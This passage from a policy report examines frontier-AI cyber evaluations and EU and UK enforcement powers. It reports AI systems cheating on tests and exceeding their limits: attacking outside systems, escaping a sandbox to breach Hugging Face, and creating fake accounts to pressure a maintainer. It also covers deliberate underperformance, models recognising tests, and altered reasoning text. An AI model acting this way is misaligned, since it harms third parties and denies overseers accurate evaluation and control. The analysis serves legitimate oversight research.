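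Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. In July 2026 UK AISI reported how often models cheated in its cyber tests, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems outside the task. It ran five models 475 times each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and the true rates may be higher because the automated monitor could have missed cases. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones.

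If four of the 18 passes in the example came from looked-up answers, the real score would be 14 out of 40, or 35%. Somebody has to review the record of each run to find such cases, because asking the model is unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that models, when asked, described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The reviewer also has to decide whether the cheating itself shows hacking skill, as breaking into the testing software does but searching for the answer does not.

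### The test that reached a real software project

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test from the same month, in which staff compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. They ran seven models 122 times in total, with the classifiers off and internet access on. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

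In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or to leave them alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. In others, it went outside the task even though it had everything it needed.

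The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. Once alerted, staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Anthropic also checked 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into real organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). OpenAI disclosed a comparable breach during tests by the same contractor, Irregular. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* records that both companies pointed out that the British test used reduced safeguards and did not represent their public products. That is true, but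 any serious test of a model's maximum ability has to reduce the safeguards.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most testing, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of how it designs tests. It had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

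The pause lasted two months. If the law had required a government hacking test before every major release, companies would have had to wait or release their models untested, so a binding regime needs at least one other laboratory that can take over the testing. The new controls may also lower scores, because an agent cut off from the internet has fewer of the tools a real attacker would have. This is another reason for a margin.

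In a follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was continuing from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So if a company shows a regulator that its model gives the right answers about safety, that is weak evidence of how the model will act.

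### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. In each one, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model then delivered malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Delivered malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
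| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

The low figures are hard to interpret. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. The reasoning of Anthropic's newer models mostly cited the limits of the task, but it also referred much more often to the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That possibility came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had better intentions or were better at detecting the test. High figures can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it might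 act differently on a real network.

Newer models are also becoming harder to oversee in general, according to the pre-release tests described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

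A good test result is weaker evidence if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 cases of a test but suspects a test in 96 of them. Only four cases show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and a model that misbehaved half the time when unsuspecting would still have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four. The other 96 cases have some value, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, but a regulator could hardly base a clearance on them. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

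A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the test measures behaviour. In tests of ability, a model can also deliberately score lower than it could. In OpenAI's 2025 research on scheming, one model reasoned that "we need to fail purposely in some to not exceed 50%", and then answered only 4 of 10 questions correctly, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI releases anti scheming research results for AI models*. Such a model could use a published pass mark to work out how many questions to fail.

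OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a less calculated case. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% when nearly identical tasks were presented as capabilities research. It did not tell users that it was doing less on the safety tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the model was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, and that OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

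Those were research tasks, and the gap may be different in a hacking test. But if a model able to solve 24 of 40 hacking tasks fell short by the same proportion, it would solve 15. The 15-point margin would still catch it, but by only one task.

Reading the chain of thought used to give testers a partial remedy. OpenAI found that Astra could follow instructions to alter its reasoning text in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning text. Testers can compare scores under different labels, as OpenAI did, or train a model on the tasks to see whether its score jumps. These checks can reveal a gap but can't prove that there is none.

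### Whether different institutes get the same result

A binding limit would be easier to defend if several governments could test a model and agree on the results. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to make their testing compatible, and ran several joint exercises that year. In November 2024 they and Singapore's institute carried out the international network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts, so it was mainly practice in working together and could not show whether the institutes would agree about a dangerous ability. UK AISI made further agreements with Germany and Australia in 2026.

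The British results suggest that testers are more likely to agree when their methods are similar. Two UK AISI reports give similar figures for the simulated attacks, with Astra at 29.2% in one and 32% in the other, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 6.3% and 7%. But Astra's rate fell substantially when the institute told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Two institutes that worded that instruction differently could therefore report very different results for the same model, even if both ran the test properly. Technical limits can also affect results. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its work, so its 8% might have been higher in a longer test.

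Testers who agree on the facts may still disagree about what explains them. UK AISI and Anthropic each analysed the July incident and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model, but they disagreed about whether newer models had improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

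Institutes that wanted matching results would have to use the same tasks, instructions, agent software, time limits and scoring rules. But a flaw in the shared test would then produce the same error everywhere. It would be sensible for one institute to repeat another's test exactly and then run its own version. If the model is over the limit in both, its developer could not easily argue that the result was due to the test method.

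### Evidence for a binding decision

A high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. If a model solves 30 of 40 hacking tasks and reviewers find no cheating in the transcripts, it has the ability. If it solves only 10, it may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or the model may have held back. A regulator can therefore reasonably require safeguards based on one well-documented high score, but needs more than a low score to declare them unnecessary.

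More drastic measures, such as taking a product off the market, should require stronger evidence. The regulator should have fixed the test and the margin beforehand, kept full records, had a second team reproduce the result, and given the company a chance to respond. It should also have tested the version that customers actually use, because an unfiltered model's hacking score doesn't show that the public product is dangerous.

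Before clearing a model, the regulator could ask the company for a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. The company states a claim, such as that releasing the model will keep the added risk of a major cyberattack within the limit. It breaks the claim into parts, gives evidence for each, and says what would prove it wrong. One part might be that the model is below the capability limit, supported by its test scores and a record of the elicitation used to get them. Another might be that the safeguards would stop 90% of misuse even if the model were above that limit, supported by the results of attempts to break the safeguards.

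Using several pieces of evidence instead of a single score means the decision doesn't depend on any one of them, provided that they can fail separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the capability claim is wrong and a 10% chance that the safeguards are worse than stated. If the two errors are unrelated, there is a 2% chance of both. If one flaw causes both, that chance could be as high as 10%. For example, a model that can recognize tests might hide an ability during the capability tests and refuse harmful requests only during the safeguard tests. The regulator should therefore look first for assumptions that several pieces of evidence share.

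In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model its best-aligned to date but conceded that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. The company also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider use by its own staff. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only during that wider use. It concludes that tests before release remain necessary but that control should rest more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

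A regulator could approve a model for a limited group of users and a fixed period, then require the company to renew its case for approval with evidence from actual use. The company would still be arguing for its own product and would have a strong incentive to leave out unfavorable evidence. The regulator would therefore need staff who can find the weakest part of the argument, and enough access to the model for them to test that part.

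## The EU's powers to demand access, withdraw a model and fine its provider

Until August 2026, EU officials could test a company's model only if the company agreed. That spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In Europe, only the British institute had tested Mythos directly.

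Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order safeguards, take a model off the EU market and fine its provider. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, only the Commission holds these powers, which it uses through the AI Office, and national authorities can only ask it to act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts this centralised enforcement as an advantage over EU data protection law, which 27 countries' authorities enforce unevenly.

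### From an alert to a court

| Step | Article | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | 90 | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| Request for information | 91 | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
| Structured dialogue | 91, 92, 93 | None, and the Office can skip it |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risk |
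| Request for measures | 93 | "Necessary and appropriate", with extra conditions for safeguards |
| Binding commitments | 93 | The provider offers them during a dialogue |
| Fine | 101 | An intentional or negligent breach, after a hearing |
| Court review | 101 | The provider appeals |

The Commission can skip steps. It can question a provider without first receiving an alert, and it can fine a provider without first ordering it to do anything.

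The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can issue an alert if a majority of its members support it, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, as an enforcement guide from the Future of Life Institute explains. An alert can concern any general-purpose model that poses a "concrete identifiable risk", including one below the compute threshold. That could help with models like DeepSeek-V3, which are unusually capable for their training compute. Businesses that build products on a model also have a right to complain, and a company's own staff can report concerns through a whistleblower tool.

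Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for anything they leave out.

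### Access to the model

If a provider's answers to a request for information are not good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate the risk, whether or not it has asked for information first.

The Act mentions access to a model through a programming interface (the connection that other software uses to reach it) and access to source code. Testers would learn little from source code alone, because a model's abilities lie mostly in its weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets procedural rules that go much further. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.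 The provider must remove any technical limit that would seriously hamper the test. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

These details address several difficulties UK AISI faced. Testers who have the weights can train a model further to bring out its full ability, and a company cannot train its model to pass test tasks it has no access to.

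The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or money with the provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months or more. The provider can object to an expert in writing. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies that make these models, so the independence check may leave even fewer to choose from. A firm such as Irregular, which ran cyber tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, would find it hard to qualify. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

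### Measures, commitments and fines

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is meant to retrieve or disable the copies customers already have. A recall would achieve little against a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies would stay in circulation.

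The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A provider can try to avoid a request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, but only if its model is classified as having systemic risk. For example, it might promise to run its hacking tests only on a network with no route to the internet. The Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. If the provider breaks the promise, the procedural rules let the Commission reopen the case.

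The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, which could include a small laboratory that gives away a powerful model.

The European Commission's *Article 101* puts four kinds of conduct under the single 3% ceiling: breaking the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a requested measure and denying access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or refuse access, but the official text contains no such tier. The lower figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, sets fines for providers of AI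 systems that give misleading information to national authorities.

The single ceiling gives companies more reason to hand over documents. If the maximum fine for hiding documents were 1%, a company whose documents proved a serious breach could save up to two-thirds of its maximum fine by hiding them.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only named outside lawyers and experts may see the most sensitive documents. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose the fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

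The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider can also challenge an order to withdraw a model. Under the general rules of EU litigation, the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A withdrawal could therefore protect the public years before the judges rule, and much sooner than a fine would have any effect.

### The gap around Article 55

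Article 53 requires providers to document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an EU representative. Article 55 contains all the extra duties for models with systemic risk, the duties that matter for risk thresholds. But Article 93(1)(a), which lets the Commission order a provider to comply, names only Articles 53 and 54.

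The Commission can order safeguards against systemic risk only under Article 93(1)(b), which requires it to have first carried out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. Meeting this test is much harder than showing that a provider broke a rule.

A company that sells a model in the systemic-risk class without ever assessing whether the model could help with cyberattacks has clearly broken Article 55. The Commission cannot order the company to do the assessment, because Article 93(1)(a) does not cover that duty. It can instead evaluate the model, doing the work that the law requires of the company, but if the tests show only modest hacking skills, there is no serious concern and so no basis for ordering safeguards.

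Two other provisions reduce the damage. The Commission can fine the company for breaching Article 55, because that article is one of the Act's "relevant provisions". The Future of Life Institute thinks this phrase also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a new model. Article 93(1)(c) also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", even without an evaluation or a proven concern.

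On a literal reading, the Commission can ban a model on less evidence than it needs to order a new safeguard. Judges are unlikely to accept that, because EU measures have to be proportionate and a provider would ask why the Commission had banned its product before trying anything milder. In practice, the Commission would probably need an evaluation for a lasting ban, as it does for a safeguard order.

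Recital 164, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives the Commission some support. In SpringLex's edition, it says that compliance should be enforceable through requests for measures, including mitigation of identified systemic risks. This suggests that the legislators did not mean to leave Article 55 out. But a recital can only help to interpret a provision, and the list in Article 93(1)(a) leaves little room for interpretation. The EU left the list unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, although adding "and 55" would have closed the gap.

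### Urgent orders

The procedural rules let the Commission act faster. Before opening formal proceedings, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and does not need a completed evaluation.

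The emergency ban in the Commission's rules is the closest thing in EU law to a power to halt a release, but its legal basis is weak. The Act requires the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that an emergency ban is neither, and that the Commission has given itself a power that only the Parliament and the member states could grant. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes the draft rules as creating no new substantive obligations. The Commission could reply that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict a model, and that the rules only set out how to do so urgently. That reply seems reasonable, but no court has considered it.

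### Models before release and in internal use

An urgent order still requires an infringement, and it is unclear how a company could infringe most of the Act with a model it has not released. The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before that point.

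The main legal dispute about the Act's powers is over this exemption. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers who spoke about the summer's incidents think the exemption puts testing outside those powers. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, also say that the rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase. The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

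The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models as well as from their sale and use. The reference to development would mean little if the duty began only at release. Providers must also notify the Commission before a model passes the compute threshold, which shows that some duties apply before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, so they have continuing duties as providers, whatever the status of the model in the test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

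The companies have the stronger argument about the definition. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. The reference to risks from development could simply mean that, once a model is on the market, its provider has to consider how it was built.

The wording of recital 97 favours the Commission a little more. It exempts models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, as quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), but companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. Under the same recital, the duties should not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes, unless these are essential for supplying a product or service to others or affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes the code for a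 commercial product is arguably essential to it, but one that only runs experiments for researchers probably is not, even though company frameworks treat automated AI research as one of the most serious dangers.

Even on the Commission's reading, the Act lets it respond to an accident with an internal model but not enforce a capability limit beforehand. Astra, for example, was still unreleased when OpenAI placed it at the Critical level. The Commission could have asked OpenAI about its safety practices, since the company sells other models in the EU, but it would have had much more trouble forcing OpenAI to hand over Astra for testing. It also had no obvious infringement on which to base an urgent order. Regnier's interpretation of the law would not have helped either, because it depends on a loss of control that has already affected the EU.

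The Commission is in its strongest position when a model is released, because a signatory's model report is due at about that time and all the duties apply from the day of release. The Commission could restrict a dangerous model within days. That would work reasonably well for a model that customers reach through the company's own servers, but it would be too late for one with downloadable weights.

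### What the July 2026 amendment added

Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office strong new powers over AI systems, but not over models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, as ChatGPT is built around OpenAI's models. The Office now has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

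National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the new powers to those of a competition authority. The table lists the new powers alongside the powers over models.

| Power | Over models | Over systems in the Office's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Provider must answer | Provider may decline a "simple" request, but not to mislead in its answer; the Office can also ask by formal decision |
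| Inspect premises and interview staff | Not provided for | Yes |
| Make commitments binding | Yes, for systemic risk | Yes |
| Impose repeated penalties until a breach ends | No clear power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting amounts, but it never gives the Commission the power to impose them on a model's provider. If it had that power, a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day on average, could face a penalty of up to €5 million a day. After about seven months, the total would exceed the maximum fine for a single breach of the rules on models, which is 3% of the company's annual turnover.

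The AI Office can carry out inspections to check AI systems but not the models underneath them, so commentators who credit it with powers of inspection are only partly right. It could visit OpenAI's premises to check whether ChatGPT follows the rules for AI systems, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, but those rules do not include the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. An inspector who found evidence about the underlying model could hardly ignore it, but a provider would contest any inspection whose real purpose was to collect such evidence. A power to inspect models would be more useful for checking internal tests than almost any power the Commission has, because the most important records of those tests never leave the company.

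### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of these rules began in mid-July 2026, before the EU's powers took effect, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment for cybersecurity tests. It exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the models had generated more than 700 agents, which worked together on the attack. The agents formed hierarchies and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Officials in Brussels also said the agents had apparently used RubyGems, a platform for software developers, to communicate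 before the attack.

Article 55 requires a provider to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible ways of correcting them. Under the Code, a signatory such as OpenAI has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, which disclosed three similar intrusions in late July, is also a signatory.

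Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says both companies did report their incidents. But she told Portuguese journalists in November that the reports had not given the Commission an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report works badly if the company has not noticed the incident. UK AISI had the same problem when its own test agents misbehaved for three days before anyone noticed.

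The Commission was slow to react in public. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe's response had been "silence", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission could not yet compel an answer or impose a fine. The duties had applied to providers since August 2025, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish a breach in July, before it had the power to fine. The Commission could avoid that argument by focusing on what OpenAI did after 2 August, for example whether it corrected its risk assessment and reported everything it then knew.

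### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office. Some sources, including the briefing on Mondaq, give Saturday 29 August. That date cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which is probably where the later date came from.

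More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, which fell into two groups. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models, how they use independent experts to test them and how they monitor them after release. Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other requests concerned copyright and went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. According to the Mondaq briefing, the figure of 30 refers to the copyright requests, so fewer companies may have had to answer the safety questions.

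The first list of recipients did not include every leading developer. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but Euronews reported in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents that the Office judged insufficient.

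Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". The July amendment uses similar words for requests that a provider of an AI system may decline to answer. A provider of a model must answer, because Article 91 states that it "shall supply" the information and Article 101 punishes failure to do so.

The Commission then narrowed its questions, asking OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Which models were responsible could decide whether the Act applies, because a model already on sale in the EU cannot easily qualify for the research exemption. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

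In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information, the mildest of its powers, and was assessing the replies. Four months after those powers began, it had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a request for measures or a fine.

### The precedent of the Digital Services Act

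The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful content online, at about the same pace. The law's duties for very large platforms started in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December. Proceedings against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that they still changed behaviour, because platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality saw the Commission asking detailed questions.

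The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after the case began. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and took as long, it would reach a decision in early 2029, when the models in the case would be obsolete. The decision could still settle what Article 55 requires, but it would come too late to address the danger that prompted the case. The Commission would have to use interim measures or binding commitments to address that danger.

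The AI Office otherwise compares fairly well, given the advantages of the team enforcing the Digital Services Act. The maximum fine under that act is 6% of turnover, twice the maximum for AI models, and Christoph notes that the team had more staff and could draw on years of competition cases. Outsiders can also observe much of what a social network does, since its posts, advertisements and design are largely public, whereas almost nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the flaw that let its agents out. The AI Office therefore depends more on companies to answer its requests honestly and accurately.

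### Dialogue first or early penalties

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. It has held the dialogues since 2025 and credits them with improving how providers assess and reduce risk. It says they would continue from August 2026 and perhaps intensify.

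This approach makes sense partly because nobody yet knows exactly what an adequate risk assessment looks like. Engineers may also discuss a weakness more openly if they do not expect to be quoted in a fining decision. A company can fix a test environment in weeks, whereas a court case takes years. If a dialogue ends in binding commitments, the Commission can enforce them.

A group of researchers and civil-society organisations made the opposite case in a letter to the Commission before the powers took effect. They urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime's credibility depends on imposing penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.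 She suggested cyber risk as a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they had not yet produced a visible warning.

Events since August support the letter on one point, that friendly contact had not given the Commission what it needed. The Commission found the voluntary documents insufficient and read about some incidents in the newspapers. A company that answers questions voluntarily can choose what to leave out, and the threat of a 3% fine discourages omissions. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also asked for the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, including their computing use and test results.

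The argument for an early fine is weaker. The obvious case, the Hugging Face breach, raises almost every doubtful point in the law, because it happened during a test, involved models that may not have been on the market, and took place before the power to fine existed. If the Commission fined OpenAI for the breach itself and lost in court, the ruling might confirm to every provider that the Act does not cover testing. An incomplete answer to the November questions, or a late report of an incident after 2 August, would make a safer first case. Both fall under the same 3% ceiling and are much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

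The Commission could also start an evaluation without accusing a provider of wrongdoing. The research exemption would not apply if it tested a model already on sale in the EU, and a worrying result would give it the "serious and substantiated concern" it needs before it can order safeguards. Companies would learn that the Office can check their claims, and the Office would find out whether its testers and secure environments are good enough to support a decision in court.

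## Giving the UK's AI Security Institute legal powers

Britain has the opposite problem from the EU. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release, but no law allows it to demand anything from a company. The UK government paper that presented the institute to Parliament, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), has no legal force, and ministers could close the institute without a vote.

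### What a company can refuse

The institute can test a model if the developer agrees, advise the developer and the government, and publish whatever is safe to publish. A developer can lawfully refuse a test, allow only a few days for it, withhold the weights, or read the findings and release the model anyway. No other British body has the powers the institute lacks. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a press release from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, points out that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release they consider too risky.

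Companies have used this freedom. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the AI Security Institute the early access it had requested to their latest models. When developers did give access, it usually let the institute send prompts through a programming interface but not see the training data. Access has since improved, and the institute now runs some tests with the developers' filters off.

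The clearest refusal came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an official as saying, "This has been our policy with every new frontier model." Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

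The institute later tested Mythos 5.1 in its follow-up to the July hacking incident, so the refusal only delayed the test, but by then it was too late to stop the release. A British access law that applied to models on the British market would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations. If a company planned to sell a model in Britain and faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments, it could comply with both by launching later in Britain.

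A company can also grant access and then ignore the results. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that some of these could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and asked for a power to delay such launches. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on their defences, but did not take up the request.

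The AI Security Institute has found a way past the protections on every system it has tested, so a law that blocked any model with a known weakness would have blocked all of them. Parliament would need to specify the minimum skill and time that bypassing a model's protections must take before the model may be sold.

### The bill that never came

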